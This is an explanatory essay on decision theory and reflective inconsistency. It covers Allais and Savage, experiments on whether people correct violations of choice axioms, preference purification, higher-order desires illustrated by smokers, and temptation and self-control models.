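Leonard Savage gave the common answers when Allais put the questions to him in Paris in 1952. Savage was an American statistician who had built his theory of rational choice on a version of this axiom. He later worked through the ticket table, kept his preference for the certain prize, and switched from D to C, writing that he had "corrected an error". Allais didn't think the original answers were an error. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing B has given up a certain fortune, while someone who draws it after choosing D would probably have got nothing anyway, so the other 89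 tickets affect how bad it is to lose. The axiom by itself requires only that the two answers match, and doesn't determine whether A and C or B and D is the better pair. *On rereading Savage* observes that a person who faces the conflict can modify either the preferences or the axiom.

### Showing people the rule

Savage and Allais both had theories to defend, so experimenters have since tried to find out which of them ordinary people would agree with. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, gave people decisions in which they were likely to violate the postulates, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. It is hard to tell from such a conversation whether someone has been convinced or is being polite.

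In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and Tversky (1974) had 29 participants make hypothetical choices of Allais's type and then read an argument for the opposite behaviour. Those who had broken the axiom read an argument like Savage's, and those who had obeyed it read one like Allais's. When they chose again, few changed their minds, and breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

Neither experiment tested beforehand whether people accepted the rule in general. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) recorded which rules each participant accepted, which rules they broke, and what they did about the conflict. The 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and every decision could affect their payment.

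In the first stage, participants saw rules drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have it applied automatically or to choose for themselves. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and chose lottery A over B and B over C would be given A rather than C. In the second stage, they made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked these choices because similar ones had produced many violations in earlier experiments. In the third stage, participants saw each rule that they had accepted and then broken, next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

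Between 82% and 90% of participants accepted each of the six rules, with 83% accepting independence. But 75% of those who accepted independence went on to break it. Across all six rules, participants who had accepted a rule broke it about as often (30% of the time) as those who had not (24%).

| Rule | Violations | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
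| Consistency: choose the same way every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you did not pick changes nothing | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: replacing one shared outcome with another changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

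(In the few remaining cases, people changed their choices and were still inconsistent, or changed their choices and dropped the rule as well.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes, meaning choices that people would not stand by once they understood the rule and what it implied. When people resolved a conflict, they usually did so in favour of the rule. This gives Savage only limited support, because independence is among the rules in the table whose violations people corrected least often. They corrected their choices in only a third of independence violations and changed nothing in nearly half.

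Some of the people who changed nothing may have been tired. People left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise choices under a given rule and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to make their own choices, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts. The share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. An unresolved conflict therefore doesn't show that someone thought about it and was happy to leave it.

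### Did the experimenters induce the agreement?

Participants who are shown a rule they broke may guess that the experimenter wants them to change their choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by using neutral language, telling participants that there were no right answers, and confronting them only with rules they had already accepted. They also included the opposite of each rule as a control, since people who follow any rule they are shown should follow these absurd ones too. Under the opposite of transitivity, for instance, if you choose A over B and B over C, you get C over A.

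On average, only 11% of participants accepted an opposite rule. When these participants then broke it, they changed their choices in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. With the real rules, participants changed their choices far more often than they dropped the rule, and obedience alone can't explain this difference.

For independence, though, the control gives a much less reassuring result. In the laboratory, people revised in favour of independence somewhat more often than in favour of its opposite, but the two patterns did not differ significantly. Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a shorter online experiment on this one axiom with 500 people:

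| Online experiment | Violations | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

People changed their choices to fit an absurd rule, the opposite of Savage's axiom, exactly as often as to fit the axiom itself. Still, more of them accepted the axiom in the abstract (75%) than accepted its opposite (25%). But the revisions are no evidence that people regarded their original choices as mistakes, because they presumably didn't think it was a mistake to break the opposite rule. Inattention could also have produced this result, and Nielsen and Rehbeck note that online participants tend to answer more carelessly.

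Revisions also varied with participants' scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which consists of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for those with above-average scores. If careful thought led people to correct their choices, we would expect the opposite pattern. A more charitable explanation is that some people use a rule to settle choices they find difficult. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule were the ones that had troubled them most, and that they had switched them all.

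In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data and ran a replication with 451 people that focused on irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules. They also found that people treat violations of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity as mistakes, but found no evidence of this for independence or the other three rules. They suggest the more demanding rules may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

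The control rules could also bias the results, since a sensible rule looks more attractive next to an absurd one. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, repeated the experiment without them. They called the rules "choice assistants", let people revisit all the relevant choices whether or not they had broken a rule, and displayed the lotteries in a way that brought out reasons for breaking the rules, such as the fear of regret. They tested branch independence, not the general independence axiom. Branch independence is the part of the axiom that matters for Allais, because his second question is his first with one shared outcome replaced by another.

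Only 40% of Herweg and colleagues' 237 main participants accepted branch independence at first, about half the share in the earlier experiment. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. They set aside cases that fit neither description. 91% of the clear violations of branch independence were intentional, as were 70% of the clear violations across all four rules they tested.

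This design probably favours Allais's position. Someone who turns down the choice assistant because she likes to make her own decisions, and then changes nothing, counts as an intentional violator even if she never understood the rule. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had accepted a rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell from 91% to 63% for branch independence and from 45% to 13% for dominance. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments therefore comes from which participants they include.

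Another way to avoid pressure from the experimenter is to let people choose again. According to Herweg and colleagues, studies that do this generally find that people's choices move closer to expected utility. The movement can be small, as in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), where the share of people violating independence fell only from 32% to 25% over repeated choices.

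Slovic and Tversky's result also counts against the idea that people simply obey, because their participants read an explicit argument for changing their choices and mostly ignored it. Herweg and colleagues report that newer, similar experiments with larger samples and real payments support this finding. The worry seems to be wrong about transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, where people clearly distinguish the real rule from its opposite. It remains open for independence. People say they like that axiom, at least when they see it alongside absurd alternatives, but no experiment has yet shown that their revisions reflect more than compliance or noise.

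### When breaking a rule is a reflective inconsistency

Suppose Ruth gives the common answers to Allais's questions and then sees the ticket table. If she reacts like Savage, she accepts the axiom and thinks she should not have chosen A and D together. In the notation used for her envy, let δ be her tendency to make that pair of choices. She would rather be without it, so S − δ ≻<sub>H</sub> S, and she is reflectively inconsistent until she changes an answer. If she reacts like Allais, she thinks the other 89 tickets are a good reason to choose differently, and she has nothing to correct. No expected utility function fits her choices in either case, but whether they are reflectively inconsistent depends on which rules she holds.

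The same interpretation can apply to the outcomes in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Participants who sincerely corrected their choices had been reflectively inconsistent and then resolved the inconsistency. Those who dropped the rule found that they didn't hold it, or held it less firmly than they had thought. Those who kept both the rule and the choices were still inconsistent, unless they had stopped paying attention.

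The disease problem differs because nearly everyone accepts the rule that the reversal breaks. Tversky and Kahneman argued that theorists can give up cancellation, the principle behind Savage's argument, but not invariance. Someone can defend choosing A and D by pointing to the regret they would feel after losing a fortune they could have had for certain. It is much harder to defend accepting 400 certain deaths when the options are described by how many people survive, but rejecting them when the options are described by how many die.

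Consistency is the closest of Nielsen and Rehbeck's six rules to invariance, and none of the people who broke it responded by dropping it. The comparison with independence is suggestive, but Bayle and colleagues' doubts also apply to consistency. There were only seven violations of the opposite rule to use as a control, so the data could hardly have settled the matter.

Herweg and colleagues also gave the same lotteries to another 112 people in a plainer format, with the prizes listed in order of size. None of them chose a dominated lottery, whereas about half of the main participants had done so at least once. This suggests that people had accepted dominance all along and followed it once the display made it easy to see. But 47% still broke branch independence. The plainer format did not reduce these violations, which is what we would expect if many people don't accept that rule in the first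 place.

Even when a person holds the rule, this kind of reflective inconsistency is milder than Ruth's envy, because the person need not disown either desire. In the disease problem, Ruth can approve of both wanting to save 200 people for certain and wanting to give all 600 a chance, but she disapproves of choosing between them based on the wording.

### Purifying preferences

When a person's choices conflict, many behavioural economists treat some of the choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those errors. Critics call this "preference purification".

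*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) takes a cautious approach. It lets an analyst discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options and rank the options using the remaining choices, but it doesn't claim to uncover true preferences beneath them. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) goes further. It takes expected utility as the correct standard, uses prospect theory to estimate how a person's choices depart from it, and then corrects for those departures.

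Ruth's answers to Allais can show how this works. Assign a utility of 0 to nothing, 1 to 100 million and 1.3 to 500 million. Suppose that she distorts probabilities, so that a 10% chance carries a weight of 0.19 in her decisions, an 11% chance a weight of 0.20, and a 99% chance a weight of 0.91. B offers a 10% chance of the top prize and a 99% chance of at least the middle one, so in a standard version of the theory she values the options as follows:

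- A: 1
- B: 0.19 × 1.3 + (0.91 − 0.19) × 1 ≈ 0.97
- C: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20
- D: 0.19 × 1.3 ≈ 0.25

She chooses A and D. To purify her preferences, the analyst replaces the weights with the true probabilities:

- A: 1
- B: 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.02
- C: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
- D: 0.10 × 1.3 = 0.13

Her purified preferences are for B and D, so the analyst concludes that she was wrong to take the certain fortune. But if the utility of 500 million is 1.07 instead of 1.3, she still chooses A and D, and her purified preferences are for A and C, the pair that Savage settled on. The analyst can't tell from her answers to Allais's questions which utility is right, and has to estimate it from her other choices. The analyst also has to assume that the distorted weights are an error rather than part of what she cares about.

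Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) attack that assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that purification treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they become choices. But psychologists have no account of how such an agent would form its preferences, and no evidence that it exists. If we gave Ruth perfect attention, memory and powers of calculation, she would see at once how the tickets line up. She might still hate the thought of losing a guaranteed fortune more than the thought of losing a long shot, without having made any mistake in her reasoning. If people construct many of their preferences as they answer, there may be no consistent preferences for the analyst to recover.

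Hausman, one of the writers they criticise, replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that purification does not require an inner rational agent. I think the best version of this reply relies on what people do when they see the conflict for themselves. Savage did not need such an agent to correct his choice. He saw that he had broken a rule he held, and decided whether to give up the rule or the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck offer a way to ask other people the same question. If Ruth says she wants her choices to obey independence, and corrects them when she sees the conflict, an adviser who helps her obey it is applying her own standard. The same approach may work outside the usual lottery experiments. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) reports that some people who bet without knowing the probabilities came to see their choices as mistakes after being led to think about them.

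This reply justifies much less correction than many purifiers want. It covers only the rules that a particular person genuinely accepts, and it is doubtful whether people genuinely accept independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck ask whether an adviser could improve people's retirement accounts by enforcing expected utility. That might help a client who sides with Savage, but it would overrule the considered preferences of a client who sides with Allais. In the disease problem, a client may fully accept invariance and still be unable to say which programme she wants. She has ruled out letting the wording decide, but someone still has to choose between saving 200 people for certain and gambling on saving all 600.

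## The smoker who wants not to want to smoke

The psychologist Keith Stanovich describes a smoker called John, who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer not to have that preference. The conflict is the same whether the choice is described as smoking or as failing to abstain. A smoker like John knows which preference he would get rid of, whereas people who see that they broke a rule they accept often can't say which of their choices should change.

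### Frankfurt's three addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard analysis of this kind of conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. A person's will, in Frankfurt's terms, is the first-order desire that moves them to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition.

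A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would understand his patients better if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire to feel the craving, but no second-order volition in its favour, because he doesn't want to take the drug.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts, all of whom will take the drug whatever they think about it:

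- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He hates his addiction and wants the second desire to win, but the craving is too strong.
- The wanton may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins. He can be clever about getting hold of the drug. He never asks whether the desire for it is one he should have.
- The willing addict is pleased with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would try to bring it back.

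An observer who recorded only what the three addicts took could not tell them apart. A utility function that assigns 1 to taking the drug and 0 to abstaining fits all three, but only the unwilling addict is reflectively inconsistent. If δ is the craving and S the goal system that contains it, the unwilling addict ranks S − δ above S, the willing addict ranks S above S − δ, and the wanton doesn't rank them at all. The wanton's desires conflict, as Ruth's do on Sundays, but he has no standard of his own by which to condemn either of them.

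Frankfurt's own interest was in free will, which he distinguished from freedom of action. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a teaching page from a university philosophy department, freedom of action is presumably action without physical restraint or coercion, while freedom of the will is the freedom to want what one wants to want. The unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will because he has a will he doesn't want and can't change it. Frankfurt also thought that this addict is not morally responsible for taking the drug. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the pair of cases is unusually useful because neither addict controls what he does. A theory that bases responsibility on control should therefore treat them alike, while one that bases it on whether an action expresses the person's self can treat them differently.

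### Ranking one's own rankings

Frankfurt's unwilling addict is overpowered, but his kind of conflict can also arise without compulsion. A smoker can rank smoking above abstaining as calmly as Ruth ranks tea above coffee, and still wish that he ranked them the other way round. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed in "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974) that such a smoker isn't contradicting himself.

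In Jeffrey's decision theory, people rank propositions, meaning statements that could be true or false. "John smokes tomorrow" is a proposition, and so is "John prefers smoking to abstaining tomorrow". John can therefore give his own preferences a place in the same ranking as his actions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could come true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition is true:

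des(X) = Σ P(w | X) × des(w),

where w stands for each of the possible situations.

Suppose John thinks he will probably still prefer smoking tomorrow, but that there is some chance he will have lost the taste for it. He is sure that if he has lost it, he won't smoke.

| Tomorrow | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| John prefers smoking and smokes | 75% | 4 |
| John prefers smoking but abstains | 15% | 1 |
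| John prefers abstaining and abstains | 10% | 6 |

The four propositions that matter then have these desirabilities:

- John smokes: 4
- John abstains: (15 × 1 + 10 × 6) / 25 = 3
- John prefers smoking: (75 × 4 + 15 × 1) / 90 = 3.5
- John prefers abstaining: 6

He ranks smoking above abstaining (4 beats 3), and he ranks preferring to abstain above preferring to smoke (6 beats 3.5).

These rankings break no axiom. All four propositions are on one numerical scale, so the ranking is complete and transitive, and John is safe from a money pump. Jeffrey's theory also requires averaging, which means that if two propositions cannot both be true, the proposition that one or the other is true must not rank above both or below both. John will either smoke or abstain, and the weighted average is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 3.75. He will also either prefer smoking or prefer abstaining, and the weighted average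 is 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.75. The two averages should be equal because each is the value of tomorrow as a whole.

The example depends on John caring about more than whether he smokes. Suppose instead that smoking were worth 4 to him and abstaining 3, whatever his tastes. Preferring to smoke would then be worth (75 × 4 + 15 × 3) / 90 ≈ 3.8, and preferring to abstain would be worth only 3, because it would lead him to abstain. He would want to keep his preference for smoking, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. In the table, John wants to lose his taste for cigarettes because abstaining is miserable for someone who has it (a value of 1) and pleasant for someone who doesn't (6).

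The numbers don't show whether John objects to the desire itself, as reflective inconsistency requires. A man could have the same numbers because his employer had promised him a bonus for losing the desire to smoke.

Jeffrey's theory also has two peculiarities that affect cases like this. First, John must think there is some chance that his preference will change. If he were certain that it wouldn't, calculating the desirability of preferring to abstain would mean dividing by zero. Second, the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains that desirability in this theory is naturally read as a proposition's value as a sign of good or bad results, whether or not it causes them. Abstaining is worth 3 in the example partly because it is a sign that the taste has gone. If the first two probabilities were 85% and 5%, abstaining would be a much stronger sign. It would then be worth (5 × 1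 + 10 × 6) / 15 ≈ 4.3, which is more than smoking, although going without cigarettes does nothing to remove the taste. Many decision theorists think abstaining's value as a sign is the wrong reason to abstain.

### Sen's fool and the economists' smoker

Sen (1977) raised the same problem in economics. In *Rational Fools*, he complained that economic theory gives each person a single preference ordering, which is supposed to reflect their interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe what they actually choose. Someone for whom these were all the same might never choose inconsistently, but Sen thought such a person "must be a bit of a fool".

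John Harsanyi had already suggested giving each person two preference orderings, one personal and one ethical. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), Sen objected that this leaves no basis for choosing when the two conflict. He proposed instead that people rank the orderings: "We need to consider rankings of preference rankings to express our moral judgments".

John can choose a cigarette, nicotine gum or nothing. There are six ways to rank these options, and he currently ranks them cigarette, gum, nothing. A ranking of rankings compares these six orders. John might think the best order is nothing, gum, cigarette, and the next best is gum, nothing, cigarette, with his present order well below both. He need not have a view about the other three. If he came to like gum best and cigarettes least, he would count that as progress, even though he would still want nicotine. A utility function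 over the three options can record only his present order, not the other five or his opinion of them.

Sen was mainly interested in morality, but he noted that people could also rank preference orderings on other grounds, such as which preferences they would have preferred to have. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) later built on his critique with alternative versions of the axiom economists use to infer preferences from choices, to define a welfare standard that doesn't depend on utility.

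These rankings apply to a person's character in general. Ferreira, whose "confirmed choices" are those that people would want themselves to repeat, has a model that applies to one choice at a time. In the draft paper *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, he supposes that a person looks back over a period and considers each choice along with the options they turned down. The model has two rankings:

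- Identification: would the person want to have chosen x on that occasion more than y? If they identify more with an option they turned down than with the one they took, the choice was a mistake by their own standards.
- Valuation: which of their actual choices matter most to them?

The second ranking separates a smoker who sees her habit as a small vice from one for whom quitting is among the most important things she could do, even though both may think every cigarette was a mistake.

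Ferreira's example is Elizabeth, who smokes and has said she would like to stop. Suppose she smokes on nine evenings and abstains on the tenth. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, one contrary choice blocks a ranking, so neither option is better for her. Ferreira refines that rule using identification, so that choices a person disowns can count as mistakes. In one version, x is better than y if the person has chosen x over y at least once and never by mistake, and every choice of y over x was a mistake. If Elizabeth disowns her choice to smoke on all nine evenings but stands by her choice to abstain, then abstaining is better for her, even though she rarely does it.

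If she smokes on all ten evenings, Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks smoking above abstaining, while Ferreira's ranks neither above the other, because she disowns the smoking but has never chosen to abstain. This result is cautious, perhaps too cautious for the heaviest smokers, who may never abstain for the one evening the rule requires. With more than two options, the refined ranking can also form a cycle, so that no option comes out best.

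| What the person ranks | What it adds to "John prefers smoking" |
|---|---|
| Smoking and abstaining (an ordinary utility function) | Nothing |
| Propositions, including those about preferences (Jeffrey) | How much he would gain from a change of taste, on the same scale as smoking |
| Whole preference orderings (Sen) | Which tastes would be an improvement, even if they fell short of the best |
| Particular past choices and the alternatives to them (Ferreira) | Which cigarettes he regards as mistakes, and how much each matters |

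Strictly speaking, Jeffrey's model has a single utility function too. Such a function can distinguish willing from unwilling smokers if it covers the smoker's own preferences, but not if it covers only smoking and abstaining.

Robert Sugden, an economist and critic of preference-based welfare standards, objects that rankings of rankings take authority away from people's everyday decisions and give it to a supposed "higher moral self". Ferreira replies that the higher-order preference need not be moral, since Elizabeth may want to stop smoking because it costs too much. He also thinks a government can respect both levels by leaving cigarettes on sale and offering her free appointments with a specialist. That seems right for Elizabeth, but it works because the two policies are compatible. When only one preference can be satisfied, someone must decide whether the higher-order one deserves authority,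 and none of these models settles that question.

### When the levels agree

Stanovich calls agreement between first-order and second-order preferences "rational integration", a term he takes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. John lacks it because he prefers to smoke but prefers not to have that preference.

In *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011), Stanovich adds a third level, at which John can weigh his wish to be rid of the taste against the taste itself. He considers which he would give up if that were the only way to have peace of mind. If he would rather keep the wish and lose the taste, his third-order judgement ratifies the second-order one and presumably adds to the pressure on him to act. He might see a doctor, join a stop-smoking programme, or keep away from smoky bars.

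John might instead find that he would rather keep smoking. He wishes he didn't want to smoke, but he cares less about that wish than about smoking. This judgement undermines his second-order preference. He is unlikely to take strong steps to stop, and over time his wish to be different may fade. His preferences would then be rationally integrated at all three levels, and he would be a contented smoker.

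John can therefore resolve the conflict in either direction, as Ruth could with her envy, and achieving rational integration doesn't prove that he has found the better one. Stanovich rejects philosophers' tendency to treat the highest level a person reaches as the true self. He compares resolving such conflicts to repairing a boat at sea, where the sailors have to stand on some planks while they replace others, and may be standing on a rotten one. A fourth or fifth level is logically possible, but he thinks three is about as many as most people can manage.

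Being able to form higher-order preferences is also different from being troubled by them. Stanovich's *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008) distinguishes the ability to examine a desire from the motive to do so. A clever person without the motive would resemble Frankfurt's wanton, who can reason well about how to get what he wants.

Stanovich thinks that the struggle to bring first-order preferences into line with higher-order ones can make the first-order preferences more sensitive to context, and he gives this as one reason why people break the axioms of choice more often than bees do. If he is right, a change of wording should sway a smoker who wants not to want to smoke more easily than one who is content with the habit. The evidence he cites is indirect. Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, found that people made fewer intransitive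 choices between products when they relied more on their feelings. This fits the idea that too much deliberation can disturb a ranking, but the experiments did not measure whether people approved of their own preferences. A direct test would compare willing and unwilling smokers on the same framing problems.

### What smokers tell interviewers

Unwilling smokers seem to be very common. *The Near-Universal Experience of Regret Among Smokers in Four Countries* (Fong, Hammond, Laux and colleagues, 2004) reports on telephone interviews with more than 8,000 adult smokers in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. About 90% agreed with the statement "If you had to do it over again, you would not have started smoking," with hardly any difference between the countries.

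People tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, which could have inflated this figure, but a neutral question gives much the same result. In *Cigarette Smokers: Rational Actors or Rational Fools?* (2001), Slovic reports an American survey with the question "If you had it to do all over again, would you start smoking?" More than 85% of adult smokers answered no, as did about 80% of smokers aged 14 to 22.

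Fewer smokers want to stop than regret having started. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank et al., 2024) reports that in a large American household survey from 2022, about 68% of smokers said they wanted to give up completely. About 53% had tried to stop during the previous year, and fewer than 9% had succeeded.

None of these questions is about desires. People who answer the first two are imagining a different past, and they can regret their first cigarette for reasons unrelated to how they now feel about their desire to smoke. A man with damaged lungs may wish he had never started and still love cigarettes without reservation. He wants cigarettes to be harmless, whereas John wants to be different himself, but both would count as regretful smokers in either survey.

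The question about stopping comes closer, because people who want to stop usually have to do something about the craving, but it is still about behaviour. A smoker might want to stop only because her landlord has banned smoking, and would be happy to keep the desire if she could move. So the surveys make it likely that reflective inconsistency is widespread among smokers, but they don't measure its rate. To measure it, an interviewer could adapt the test for Ruth's envy. Smokers would be asked whether they would take a safe, free pill that removed only the desire to smoke, and then whether they would still take it if cigarettes did no harm. A smoker who answered yes to both would object to the desire itself.

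### Saying it because it sounds good

Even if the question is perfectly worded, when John tells an interviewer that he would rather not want to smoke, he may be reporting a preference about his preferences, or he may only believe that this is a good thing to say or think. Smoking is unpopular, and a smoker who is sorry about it makes a better impression than one who isn't. In a forum discussion headed *You’re allowed to say “X is the action I would want to take, but I wouldn’t be able to”*, one commenter argues, without offering data, that people judge smokers less harshly if they claim to be helpless addicts than if they say they like it and it's nobody else's business.

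The objection is serious because most of the evidence for higher-order preferences is what people say. Economists can infer from the cigarettes John buys that he prefers smoking. But his second-order preference doesn't determine what he does, and if he never acts on it, an observer has little evidence of it except what he says.

We can still look for situations in which wanting to be different and wanting to look good lead to different behaviour. An insincere smoker has no reason to make a sacrifice when nobody is watching. The 53% who had tried to stop in the past year did more than talk, but some may have been trying to please their families, and a brief attempt takes little effort. Better evidence comes from people who accept a contract under which they lose their own money if they smoke.

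Another approach is to avoid asking about smoking. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2005) compares American and Canadian surveys of general happiness with changes in cigarette taxes. When taxes rose, people with the characteristics of likely smokers reported being happier. The happiness question did not mention cigarettes, so respondents had no reason to give a respectable answer about them. The result is hard to explain if most smokers are content with their habit and only pretend to regret it, since a tax would then make something they enjoy more expensive. But being happier is not the same as approving of one's desires, and Gruber and Mullainathan had to predict who smoked from other information about the respondents.

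Even if John is sincere in believing that it would be better not to want cigarettes, he may have no wish to change. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Ferreira quotes, held that to value something is to desire to desire it. His thoughtful addict wants the high but also very much wants to be rid of that desire. On Lewis's account, if John has the belief but no desire to be different, he doesn't yet value abstaining. He has an opinion about smokers that applies to himself, and he is closer to the wanton than to the unwilling addict.

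John's answer may also depend on how the question is worded, as Ruth's might about her envy. He might say yes if asked whether he would like to be free of his craving, but no if asked whether he would like to lose one of his daily pleasures. That would be a preference reversal about his own preferences, and neither answer would reliably show what he wants to want.

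## The person who pays to remove a temptation

A smoker risks nothing by telling an interviewer that he wants to lose his craving, but some smokers go further and hand over money that they will forfeit if they smoke. People make such arrangements because they expect their preferences to change when they are tempted, and preferences often do change simply because a reward gets closer.

### A ranking that flips with the date

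Suppose Ruth can have £50 after 10 days or £100 after 15 days. Psychologists often describe how people value delayed rewards with a hyperbolic formula:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay),

where a higher k means a more impatient person. Let Ruth's k be 1 per day. Few people are that impatient about money, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

| When Ruth compares them | £50 on day 10 | £100 on day 15 |
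|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 / 11 ≈ 4.5 | 100 / 16 ≈ 6.3 |
| Day 6 | 50 / 5 = 10 | 100 / 10 = 10 |
| Day 10 | 50 / 1 = 50 | 100 / 6 ≈ 16.7 |

Today she prefers the £100, but after day 6 she prefers the £50, and on day 10 she takes it. The £100 always comes five days after the £50. Today those five days raise the number she divides by from 11 to 16, and twice the money is enough to make up for that. On day 10 they raise it from 1 to 6, and twice the money is far too little to make up for a sixfold increase.

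Under exponential discounting, each day of waiting removes the same proportion of a reward's value:

value = amount × d<sup>delay</sup>,

where d is a number below 1. The £100 then scores higher whenever 2 × d<sup>5</sup> is more than 1, which means whenever d is above about 0.87. Today's date does not appear in that condition, so the ranking never flips. With a d of 0.9, Ruth would prefer the £100 today (20.6 against 17.4) and on day 10 (59 against 50). With a d of 0.8 she would prefer the £50 on both dates. She would be impatient, but she would not change her mind.

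Many economists use a compromise called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, or present bias. They discount exponentially and then multiply the value of anything that isn't immediate by a further constant, say 0.7. With a d of 0.9, the £100 is still worth more than the £50 today (14.4 against 12.2), but on day 10 it is worth only 41, which is less than the £50 available immediately.

Only the date of the question has changed. Ruth's options are worded as before, and she hasn't been asked to price them. Her reversal violates invariance if the date is irrelevant to what she is choosing, but sometimes the date matters. If her boiler broke down on day 8, she has a good reason to want £50 at once.

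### Why the flip is not enough

Imagine three of Ruth's colleagues who all plan to wait for the £100 but take the £50. One is annoyed with herself and wishes she didn't weaken like that. Another decides that her plan was needlessly strict and is glad to have the money. The third never thinks about it again. Like Frankfurt's three addicts, they differ in a way their choices don't show.

In his draft on reflexive preferences, Ferreira distinguishes two ways a person's choices can change. She may alternate between competing motives, or she may have a single set of preferences that develops with experience. He argues that in either case, a change she identifies with does not come from a faulty mechanism, even though it makes her choices inconsistent.

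Suppose that on the first day one of the colleagues pays £2 to have the £50 option cancelled. Standard theory has trouble explaining this, because an option she doesn't want should do her no harm. A colleague who would be happy with either choice has no reason to pay. We can therefore infer from the payment, but not from the flip, that she disapproves in advance of what she expects to do.

A person can disapprove of a future choice without disapproving of the desire behind it. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz modelled commitment as a contest in which the present self tries to outmanoeuvre a future self with different preferences. On that account, Ruth might cancel the £50 without disapproving of her desire, just as she might lock the stationery cupboard to keep a colleague out. Someone who pays to remove an option that she does *not* expect to choose reveals more about her attitude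 to the desire itself, because she can't be paying to change her behaviour.

### Choosing the menu before the meal

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a theory that has room for such people. Ruth decides in the morning where to have lunch. She isn't hungry yet, and thinks it would be better to eat a vegetarian dish than a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. In the morning she ranks menus, each of which is a set of dishes that a restaurant might offer her:

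- The hamburger is a *temptation* if she prefers a menu with only the vegetarian dish to a menu with both.
- She has *self-control* if she also prefers the menu with both to a menu with only the hamburger. She expects to resist, so the vegetarian dish is worth having on the menu.
- The temptation is *overwhelming* if she is indifferent between the menu with both and the menu with only the hamburger, because she would eat the hamburger either way.

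Someone who feels no temptation judges each menu by its best dish and is indifferent between the vegetarian menu and the menu with both.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that if a person's ranking of menus obeys four axioms, two functions can represent it. One function, u, gives the value of a dish when there is nothing else to choose. The other, v, gives its power to tempt. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max<sub>x in A</sub> [u(x) + v(x)] − max<sub>y in A</sub> v(y).

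At lunchtime, the person picks the dish with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting dish on the menu minus the v of the dish she picks. Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 1, while the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 5:

| Menu | What Ruth eats | u of that dish | Cost of self-control | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | Vegetarian dish | 10 | 0 | 10 |
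| Both | Vegetarian dish (10 + 1 beats 4 + 5) | 10 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 6 |
| Hamburger only | Hamburger | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Ruth eats the same lunch from the first two menus, yet she would give up 4 units of value to have the first instead of the second. If the hamburger's v rose to 9, she would eat it, because 4 + 9 is greater than 10 + 1, and the menu with both would be worth 4, the same as the menu with only the hamburger.

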